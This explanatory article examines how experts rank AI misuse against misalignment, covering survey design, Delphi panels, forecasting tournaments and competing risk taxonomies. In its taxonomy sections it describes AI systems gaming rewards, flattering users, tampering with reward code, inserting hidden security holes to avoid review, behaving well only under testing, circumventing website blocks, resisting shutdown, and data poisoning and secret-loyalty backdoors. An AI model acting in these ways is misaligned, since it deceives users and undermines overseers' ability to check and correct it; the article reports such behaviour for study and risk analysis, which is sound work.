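# How experts rank AI misalignment against AI misuse as risk priorities

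## What it means to rank one AI risk above another

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can hurt people because someone uses it to do harm, which researchers call misuse, or because the system itself pursues a goal that nobody intended, which they call misalignment. Both can cause the same injury. For example, patients at two hospitals might each miss an urgent operation because the scheduling computers are down. At the first hospital, a criminal has used an AI system to write malicious software and is holding the computers to ransom. At the second, staff told an AI system to keep running costs low, and it switched off the scheduling server because the server was expensive, although nobody wanted it to do that.

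The patients are equally badly off, but the two cases call for different precautions. Better security might have stopped the criminal, but it would not have stopped the cost-cutting system, whose operators needed a way to check what it was aiming at and to stop it in time. Money and attention for such precautions are scarce, so governments, companies and research funders often ask experts which kind of risk to put first. The experts disagree, partly because they hold different beliefs about the world and partly because they are answering different questions.

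### Four meanings of "ranks higher"

An expert who ranks misuse above misalignment may mean that misuse is more likely to happen within some period, or that it would do more damage if it happened. The expert may also mean only that misuse worries them more, or that the next dollar should go to preventing it. One person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject the others. The table shows how, using invented numbers for an imaginary country over five years.

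| Meaning of "ranks higher" | Misuse: an AI-assisted attack | Misalignment: a system with an unintended goal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely: chance of one such event | 30% | 5% | Misuse |
| More severe: deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 20,000 | Misalignment |
| More worrying: experts out of 100 who call it the bigger worry | 40 | 60 | Misalignment |
| More deserving of effort: expected deaths that an extra $10 million would prevent | 150 | 100 | Misuse |

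Multiplying the chance of each disaster by its death toll gives 300 expected deaths for misuse and 1,000 for misalignment. Risk managers often rank risks this way, and by this measure misalignment is more than three times as bad. Misuse still ranks higher in the last row because the example assumes that $10 million would halve the chance of an attack, from 30% to 15%, but cut the chance of the misalignment disaster only from 5% to 4.5%. Researchers use the term "tractability" for how much extra effort reduces a risk.

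Experts don't use a set formula to decide how much a risk concerns them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separately asked 272 specialists how severe various AI risks were and which ones concerned them most. The researchers caution that stated concern may partly reflect how readily a risk comes to mind, or considerations that a severity scale leaves out. They did not ask how tractable each risk was, so a high ranking in their results reflects a judgment about danger, and a reader deciding where to spend money needs more information.

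### Question formats

The simplest way to compare risks is to have people rate each one separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked machine-learning researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, on a scale that ran up to "extreme". Respondents have to consider each item, so a risk cannot rank low merely because someone forgot it. But they can give several risks the top rating, and a person who rates both misuse and misalignment as extreme has not ranked them. Any order comes from comparing averages, and a small difference between averages may mean very little. Averages are also harder to compare when people rate only the subjects they know, as the specialists did in the severity questions that Saeri and colleagues set. The averages for cyberattacks and misalignment then come from partly different people, each perhaps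 more alarmed than most about their own subject.

To measure concern, Saeri and colleagues showed every specialist the same 24 risks and let each select up to three, in no order. They decided against a full ranking because ordering 24 items is tiring and the lower places are unreliable. Limiting the selections forces specialists to choose between risks, but a risk that everyone would place fourth scores zero, and one that a specialist finds far more concerning than the rest counts the same as their third choice. Another problem is that people who must weigh a whole list at once may settle for a passable answer instead of an accurate one, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists discuss research.

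How researchers divide the list into entries matters at least as much. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2002, when pollsters asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy. Respondents chose domestic policy by 52% to 34%. When other respondents got the same question with "the war on terrorism" in place of "foreign policy", domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. The list of 24 AI risks has three entries under malicious actors and misuse but only one for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones, so people who fear misuse can split their choices among three entries. Adding the three percentages does not fix this, because anyone who chose two of those entries would be counted twice.

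*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Answers to a question like this show what comes to mind without prompting, but not what people think of the risks they left out. Most respondents could still consider a risk serious even if hardly anyone mentioned it. The question format can make a large difference. When Pew Research Center asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it when there was no list.

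Merging or splitting the categories used to sort open-ended answers can also change which worry ranks first, even if no respondent changes their mind. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. They separated "malicious use" from "misuse", which they described as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example of misuse refers to a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. They also separated "alignment and control" from "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Respondents skip open questions more often than closed ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates ...*, and about one in eight left this one blank.

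Probabilities seem to be the most informative answers, since a reader can compare them, multiply them by the size of a harm and, for events that come soon enough, check them. But they shift easily with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. They gave some researchers future years and asked for the probability that it would happen by each one, and gave others probabilities and asked for the years. The date with even odds was 34 years away under one wording and 17 under the other, and the team could not say which was closer to the truth.

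Knowing a subject well does not prevent overconfidence either. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the true figure 75% of the time, but the ranges contained it less than half the time. The experts still did better than laypeople. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* treats such biases as normal, and advises assessors to define the question well and design the interview to counter them. Researchers rarely take these steps for a two-line question in an online survey.

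O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions for different reasons. They argue that asking researchers for the odds of extinction treats them as having special insight into the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and excludes other ways of framing the danger. Grace and colleagues claim less for their numbers than this objection suggests. They call researchers' predictions one piece of the puzzle and not a reliable guide to the truth. The objection does seem right that a single average hides uncertainty and disagreement. It is a weaker argument for using only free-text answers, because a policymaker cannot learn from a count of people's main worries whether a risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

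An average severity score and the chance of catastrophe can rank two risks in opposite orders, even when both come from the same answers. To measure severity, Saeri and colleagues had each specialist spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and then took averages. This score mixes likelihood with severity. An expert who puts 80 points on negligible and 20 on catastrophic produces a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. An expert who is certain of minor harm (2) produces a higher score, 2.0, even though "minor" on this scale means injuries without deaths and "catastrophic" can mean more than a million deaths.

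### Delphi studies and forecasting tournaments

These questions can go out once, by email, to people who never hear what anyone else thought. Two methods add an exchange of views.

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questionnaire in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and each expert may revise their answers. Anonymity keeps an expert's reputation from swaying the others, and sharing reasons helps clear up disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently.

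In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for questions that events will later settle, and the organisers score them for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this works badly for existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also rewarded explanations in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants had an incentive to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they forecast first alone, then in separate groups of subject experts and practised generalist forecasters, and then in mixed groups.

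### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest experts to find in large numbers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group. They wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv, including social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who only apply it, and analysed 4,260 replies. Such people know a lot about how the systems work, but they may know little about crime, war or regulation, and few have practised forecasting. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. Another researcher, who had ignored an invitation to take part, suspects that the replies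 come disproportionately from junior people and from those keen to be heard.

Specialists in AI risk study the harms themselves. Unlike most paper authors, they have thought about how a cyberattack or a loss of control might unfold. Members of the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI governance and risk, so the panel included policy advisers as well as technical researchers. Specialists have also chosen to spend their working lives on the subject. Some panellists volunteered for the study, and the organisers concede that they may be more worried than the field at large.

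Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting track record. The term comes from a four-year contest on geopolitical and economic questions that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers and put them into teams that beat the agency's analysts. These volunteers stood out more for their readiness to change their minds as the facts changed than for subject knowledge. It is much less clear whether that habit carries over to an unprecedented technology, on questions that may take decades to settle.

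Some of the differences between experts may reflect what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If a future AI system is a tool with no goals of its own, the main risk is misuse rather than misalignment. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and Field suggests that explaining those ideas better would help. Perhaps it would, but the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. The sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme.

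The tournament gives some reason to doubt that explaining a disagreement is enough to resolve it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with an incentive to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. Track records have not settled the disagreement so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate after 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and that a participant's accuracy on those questions was unrelated to their view of long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and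 the superforecasters 9.7%.

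## How risk taxonomies define misalignment and misuse

Risk taxonomies sort AI risks into defined categories, but their definitions of misuse and misalignment differ. A harm that counts as misuse in one taxonomy can count as misalignment in another, or as neither. Two experts who rank misuse and misalignment in opposite orders may therefore only be using the words differently.

### How a system comes to have the wrong goal

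Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs more than others, rather than by writing its goals into code. The system learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. This can go wrong because the reward measures the wrong thing, or because the system generalises incorrectly from its training.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means satisfying a measure without achieving the aim behind it. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to give sound opinions might reward it for answers that people score highly. If people give higher scores to answers they already agree with, the chatbot can earn more reward by agreeing with them than by being right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this tendency. When a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it, the model's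 verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine a system that writes code for human programmers to review. As long as the reviewers look closely, a system that aims to write good code and one that aims to get its code accepted will behave in much the same way. As the developers come to trust the system, they give it more permissions and check its work less often. If its goal was to get code accepted, it now has easier ways to do that, such as adding a security hole that lets it release later changes without review.

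Both problems can occur together. In the coding example, the reward is flawed too, because it is based on accepted changes and doesn't account for faults that appear later. The DeepMind team also cites an experiment in which models had small opportunities to game their reward during training, such as by flattering users. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change the reward itself.

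Shah and colleagues consider flawed rewards very common and hard to avoid. But as of 2025 they had not yet seen training give a system an unwanted goal that it pursues over a long period, and they rated this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. An expert could therefore accept that reward hacking happens all the time and still rank misalignment low, because the most severe scenarios require such a long-term goal.

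### Older and newer categories

Researchers used to divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system fails, and misuse, in which a person abuses it. In a 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that this division left out harms arising from the wider situation, such as when competition pushes companies to release systems too early. They added structure as a third category. In this scheme, misalignment is a kind of accident because no person wanted the result.

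Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which divides risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In effect, it splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes. The team chose the areas because each calls for different precautions, and they warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts accidents in a single category, "malfunctions", alongside categories for malicious use and systemic risks. The report, written for policymakers with contributions from more than 100 experts, focuses on risks from the most capable systems.

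*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, compiles 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The first classification groups them into 24 subdomains by type of hazard or harm. Saeri and colleagues later asked their specialists about these 24 risks. The second classification records who or what causes a risk (the entity), whether the result is intentional (the intent) and whether it occurs before or after the system's release (the timing).

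The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a legal purpose. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out a way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary and the chapter concerns providers of the most advanced models, as its chairs explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks:

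- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

### Who has to intend the harm

DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both require harm that goes against the developer's wishes. Misuse requires a user who intentionally uses a system to cause that harm, while misalignment requires a system that knowingly causes it. Because both definitions depend on the developer's intentions, they work well for a hacker who tricks a chatbot but badly when the developer has bad intentions.

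Slattery and colleagues use a broader standard. They place misalignment in subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It covers systems that act against ethical standards or human goals, especially the goals of designers or users, so a system that does what its designer wants could still belong there if it acts against its users' goals. Misuse takes up three subdomains: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2); and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3). Subdomain 4.3 includes minor wrongdoing, such as a student handing in an AI-written essay, as well as serious crimes such as blackmail.

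Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by cause, counting an outcome as intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal. The goal could belong to a person or an AI system and did not have to be malicious. The table shows the results for misuse and misalignment, and for dangerous capabilities, a subdomain that overlaps with both.

| Subdomain | Caused by people | Caused by an AI system | Intentional | After release |
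|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72% | 11% | 89% | 90% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 14% | 85% | 89% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and manipulation | 81% | 6% | 82% | 94% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 74% | 52% | 33% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 7% | 90% | 70% | 45% |

The misuse figures are largely as expected, but the misalignment figures are more surprising. The original documents present 52% of misalignment risks as intentional and only 14% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. An outcome that the developer considers an accident can be the expected result of the system's own goal. A few documents attribute misalignment to people instead, and the attribution can depend on whether an author writes that designers chose a poor reward or that the system exploited the reward.

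These percentages reflect how authors write about risks, not how often harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks the same way. They concede that naming either a person or an AI system as the cause is a simplification, since many harms come from the two interacting.

In the International AI Safety Report, malicious use requires a person who intentionally uses AI to cause harm, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters, don't require intent. The four names on the EU list don't refer to intent. Cyber offence, for instance, could involve either a criminal using an AI tool or an AI system that breaks into computers on its own.

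### What the system has to know

Only Shah and colleagues at DeepMind make knowledge part of the definition of misalignment, and they use the word "know" very broadly. If the reason for a harmful output lies in the system or its training, they call it intrinsic and count the system as misaligned. If the reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, they call it extrinsic and count the output as a mistake. The system does not have to be able to state an intrinsic reason. It is enough that researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity.

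A system that marks down loan applications from a minority group is misaligned, even though it has no plan to hurt anyone, because the reason is intrinsic: some part of the model responds to group membership. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone without being told that they are at a funeral, this is a mistake, because the joke would normally have been funny and the harm depends on a fact outside the system.

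The definition also covers a system that has learned to treat a harmful action as right. In one of the team's scenarios, developers reward a trading system for making money and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information, so in effect they reward undetected fraud. The system may come to treat these trades as legitimate, but it would still be misaligned because the fraud results from its training.

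Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes because the precautions differ. Testing and gradual release work well against mistakes because no adversary is trying to get past the tests, but a badly misaligned system might behave well during testing and pursue its own goal afterwards. They also think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan.

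The distinction is useful for engineers, but few people use "knowingly" in this sense. Someone who hears that misalignment means knowingly causing harm may picture a scheming machine and consider the risk unlikely. But the DeepMind category also includes biased loan decisions, which have already happened. Two experts could therefore read the same definition and rate different risks, one much more likely than the other.

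Slattery and colleagues place risks in subdomain 7.1 without considering what the system knows. They have a separate subdomain, 7.3, for systems that lack the necessary skill or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Bengio and colleagues divide malfunctions similarly, with one section on reliability and another on loss of control.

### Loss of control in place of misalignment

The EU code and the International AI Safety Report list loss of control where the other two taxonomies list misalignment. Misalignment is a fault in a system's goals or behaviour, while loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned under the DeepMind definition, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off.

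*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that writers often link loss of control closely to misalignment, but argues that there are many other routes to it. For example, humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The paper also shows how much existing definitions vary. Some authors mean that people lose oversight of AI systems, others that the systems operate outside human control, and others that the systems actively undermine that control.

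Shah and colleagues classify loss of control as misalignment if a system actively causes it against its developer's intent, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over political and economic responsibilities until they can no longer take them back. The repository similarly puts systems that resist being shut down in 7.1 and people who delegate too many decisions in 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy".

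Using the term "loss of control" instead of "misalignment" probably affects rankings. Loss of control excludes minor, frequent misalignment, so an expert may well judge it less likely but more severe than misalignment. A survey that compares loss of control with misuse is comparing an extreme outcome with a category that can include anything from plagiarism to causing a pandemic.

### Misuse with and without bad intent

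Authors often define "misuse" less carefully. Ananya Karanam, the main coder of the free-text answers in the University College London survey, writes that people in AI policy use the word frequently but rarely define it. Researchers who named misuse as their main worry seldom described a specific use, so it was unclear who they thought would misuse AI and whether that person would intend harm. Karanam argues that the word can then become a catch-all that obscures who is responsible.

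O'Donovan and colleagues distinguish "malicious use" from "misuse", which they use to mean merely incorrect use. They also have categories for "overuse", which includes using AI where it is unnecessary, and "uncritical use", which means trusting it blindly or using it carelessly. These distinctions are sensible, but they conflict with DeepMind's vocabulary, in which misuse is always deliberate. A finding that experts worry about misuse would therefore refer to deliberate acts under DeepMind's definition, but could refer to honest mistakes under O'Donovan and colleagues' definition.

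The DeepMind definition of misuse does not cover all deliberate harm, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. It leaves out a government that spies on its citizens with a system its developer made for that purpose. Slattery and colleagues would call this misuse under 4.1, whatever the developer wanted. The case also fits a 2018 definition that the DeepMind team quotes, which covers anyone who deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine other people's security.

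Counting careless use as misuse makes misuse more common. It probably also lowers the average severity, since most careless users do limited damage. The broader definition could therefore move misuse up in a ranking by likelihood and down in a ranking by average severity, even if nobody's beliefs about the world changed.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each taxonomy's definitions to five cases that are hard to classify. The original documents discuss some of these cases, and the other placements are inferences from the definitions or, for the EU code, from the names of its four risks.

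| Case | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets help with a pathogen | Weapons and mass harm (4.2), possibly also dangerous capabilities (7.2) | Misuse | Malicious use | Biological threats |
| An agent works around a website's restriction | AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) | Misalignment, or a mistake if it lacked key information | Malfunction | Loss of control or cyber offence, if serious enough |
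| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Attacks on AI systems (2.2), with effects that may fit 7.1 | Both misuse and misalignment | Malicious use that causes a malfunction | Depends on what the model then does |
| A developer makes a model secretly loyal to himself | Power centralisation (6.1), possibly also 7.1 | Neither, unless he acts against his own company | Malicious use | Depends on what he does with it |
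| A patient trusts a wrong diagnosis | False information (3.1) or overreliance (5.1) | Mistake, or misalignment if training encouraged the error | Malfunction | None of the four |

The attacker with the pathogen is the easiest case to classify, because a person wants to do harm and uses AI as a tool. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind give almost the same example, in which a system guides an amateur through obtaining a dangerous organism and releasing it. It is still misuse if the attacker pretends to be developing a vaccine, because the classification depends on the person's actual purpose. Shah and colleagues treat resistance to such tricks as part of the defence against misuse. This seems right, since there would be no harm without the attacker, though one could argue that the model is also misaligned if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests and it gave in.

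An agent that gets around a restriction is harder to classify. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect shops' opening hours from a public website. The site blocks the agent from one of the pages, and the agent finds another way to reach it instead of stopping. The task was harmless, so nobody was misusing the system, and the remaining categories are misalignment and mistakes.

Under the DeepMind definitions, whether the agent was misaligned depends on why it carried on. If its training rewarded finishing tasks and gave no credit for stopping at a barrier, the reason was intrinsic and the agent was misaligned. If it had no way to tell that the barrier was deliberate, it made a mistake. Its behaviour could look identical in both cases, so a description of the incident may not be enough to classify it. The same problem arises with the hospital system that switched off a server to save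 money. It was misaligned if it had learned to put savings ahead of patients, but it made a mistake if it had no information that the server scheduled operations.

The repository's causal categories depend less on the agent's inner workings. An AI system caused the event, and the event counts as intentional even without malice, because getting past the restriction was presumably an expected step towards finishing the task. The timing depends on who was using the system, since Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users rather than only by developers. The same behaviour would be a pre-deployment risk if it occurred in a company's tests of an unreleased model, and a post-deployment risk if it occurred while a customer was using the model.

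An attacker can poison a model's training data by adding harmful examples, so that the model later misbehaves without further instructions. Shah and colleagues list faulty training data among the sources of misalignment, and their definition of misuse includes modifying a system to cause harm, so poisoning fits both categories. They expect such overlaps and recommend combining the precautions for each. Here that would mean protecting the data from the attacker and checking the model's behaviour afterwards.

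Slattery and colleagues list poisoning under subdomain 2.2, which covers attacks on AI systems, in the privacy and security domain. In the frameworks they studied, 78% of the risks in this subdomain are attributed to people and 75% are presented as intentional, similar to the three misuse subdomains. But comparing only the misuse subdomains with 7.1 would leave out poisoning.

The DeepMind scheme does not cover some secretly loyal models. For example, the head of an AI company might train a model to look neutral but favour his interests whenever it can. The model is not misaligned under DeepMind's definition, because it does what its developer intends. He is not misusing it either, because he is the developer and so is not acting against the developer's intent. If a single employee did the same thing without the company's knowledge, it would count as misuse, because the employee would be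 modifying the system against the company's wishes.

Other definitions make the case easier to classify. If misuse means that a person uses AI to cause harm, the head of the company is misusing the model. Making a system obedient doesn't ensure that the person it obeys is trustworthy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue more generally that highly capable systems aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although in principle some approaches would not.

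The loyal model could fit several of the repository's categories. It fits 6.1 if its main result is to concentrate power in a few hands, and it could fit 7.1 because the model works against its users. An expert who fears this scenario most might therefore choose power centralisation from a list of risks, and an analyst would have no reason to count that answer as concern about misuse.

A wrong AI diagnosis can harm a patient without anyone intending harm. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only digital records may decide badly. They would call that a mistake. But if the patient says that the lump is surely harmless, and the system agrees because its training rewarded agreement, the reason for the error is intrinsic to the system and the same wrong diagnosis counts as misalignment.

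O'Donovan and colleagues might code a worry about such a patient as "uncritical use", or as "performance" if the respondent stressed the system's error. The repository similarly separates overreliance from false information, and the label affects who gets the blame. Its source documents attribute 87% of false-information risks to AI systems, but they attribute 45% of overreliance risks to people and 23% to AI systems. The patient's case does not clearly fit any risk on the EU list. According to CSET, providers should also look for other systemic risks to public health, but one bad diagnosis would hardly qualify. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also applies to providers of general-purpose models, not to the AI systems that others build with them.

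### Why dangerous capabilities belong to both

Subdomain 7.2 of the repository covers AI systems that develop, access or receive abilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm, such as deception, cyber-offence, weapons development and self-proliferation (the ability to copy themselves to other computers). Slattery and colleagues write that the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures.

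The dangerous capabilities subdomain falls between misuse and misalignment because a capability is only a precondition for harm. A model that can break into well-defended computers could help a thief or use that skill to escape its developer's restrictions. Slattery and colleagues put dangerous capabilities next to misalignment, in the domain for AI system safety and failures, and their source documents attribute 90% of these risks to AI systems. That placement makes the subdomain look closer to misalignment than its definition suggests.

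Some of the abilities are more relevant to misalignment or to misuse. Situational awareness, which includes a system's ability to tell when people are testing or monitoring it, is most useful to a system that is concealing something, while step-by-step help with building a weapon is most useful to a person. Cyber-offence and persuasion could be about equally useful to a system or a person.

Saeri and colleagues tried to separate the subdomain for dangerous capabilities from the one for weapons and cyberattacks. They place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from any of misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that the two subdomains overlap in practice and that help with making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

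The DeepMind team does not treat dangerous capabilities as a separate area of risk. It tests models for these capabilities and calls for stronger safeguards against misuse when a model could enable severe harm. But it also lists improving capabilities, especially the ability to plan, among the conditions for the form of misalignment it fears most, in which a system knowingly pursues an unwanted goal and disempowers people to achieve it. More capable models can therefore increase the risk of both misuse and misalignment.

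An expert who picks "dangerous capabilities" from a list of risks may be worried about terrorists or about systems that nobody can control, and the answer alone does not show which. If experts can pick only a few risks, the "dangerous capabilities" option may also take votes from weapons or misalignment.

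## What 272 AI risk specialists judged

Few surveys have asked one panel to judge misuse and misalignment on a common scale. Saeri and colleagues did so in a June 2026 Delphi study covering 24 risks over five years. Their panel judged the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, and more panellists named it among their top concerns. But the probabilities differ by only about four percentage points, and both results depend on how the study divided the risks into categories.

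### The panel and its three rounds

The organisers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They invited 826 experts this way, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so participants came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves.

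Most of the panellists in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were at universities or other research organisations, and about four in five came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models), and only twelve for a government. The panel also included staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

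The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, panellists saw their earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but may also have encouraged them to leave answers unchanged. Of the panellists, 214 finished all three rounds.

Each panellist rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, out of a list of 24, and the organisers took their word for it. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 to 163, with 125 self-declared experts rating misalignment and 84 rating weapons and cyberattacks.

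To help panellists divide their 100 points among the five levels of harm, the organisers defined each level for ten types of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, panellists had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic for its financial losses alone.

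### The chance of catastrophe

Panellists answered the severity question for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, adding no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce those risks. The table shows the average answers for the five subdomains most relevant to misuse and misalignment, with 95% intervals for two of them. The last column comes from a separate question about top concerns.

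| Risk | Self-declared experts | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence (misuse) | 96 | 5–21% | 5–10% | 22.1% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation (misuse) | 93 | 5–21% | 5–10% | 21.6% at most |
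| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | about 18% |
| Dangerous capabilities (both) | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 21.6% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the misalignment figure by 8 points to 9%. Adding these two numbers gives a starting figure of about 17%, or between 16% and 18% allowing for rounding.

Ranges for the other two misuse risks, disinformation and fraud, can be inferred from the results reported for the whole list. With mitigations, both had a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, because every risk kept at least a 5% chance and neither was among the five that stayed above 10%. Under business as usual, they cannot have exceeded 21%, because dangerous capabilities and weapons had the two highest probabilities. Either could have been above or below misalignment, so the results do not show that experts considered every kind of misuse more dangerous than misalignment.

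The order changes slightly when the risks are ranked by average severity. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers all scored 3.49 out of 5, then power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. Misalignment was outside this top five, even though the panel gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than the 12.8% it gave false information. Presumably the experts on false information were more confident that it would do at least moderate harm, while the misalignment experts put more of their points at the two ends of the scale.

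The panel ranked misalignment below weapons but did not consider it a minor risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. They also warn that the averages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated estimates of how often such events would happen. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths.

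### The effect of mitigations

Mitigations reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by somewhat under half for weapons, dangerous capabilities and misalignment alike, so the order didn't change. Weapons' lead over misalignment narrowed from about four points to about three.

This small gap has attracted more attention than it deserves because 10% falls between the two figures. Weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%, are among the five risks the researchers single out as stubborn, while misalignment, at 9%, is not. But the researchers chose 10% only as a convenient reference level, and they say small changes to the scale's wording could move a risk across it.

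Saeri and colleagues also accept that the panellists probably had different policies in mind. They deliberately described mitigations in a single sentence, because they worried that something more specific, such as a share of GDP, would give people a number to fix on without helping them picture the result. One panellist who expected large benefits from mitigating misalignment was thinking partly of slowing AI progress and forcing companies to improve their internal security, which goes well beyond what many people would call pragmatic. Another objected to the term "cost-effective" and argued that nobody cuts corners to save money in nuclear safety.

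The researchers offer three possible reasons why the largest reductions were mostly for risks that started high. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may know of precautions already under way, or the higher numbers may have had more room to fall. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. A panellist discussing people who rely too much on AI suggested a fourth, that perhaps everyone subtracts a round number such as 5 or 10 points.

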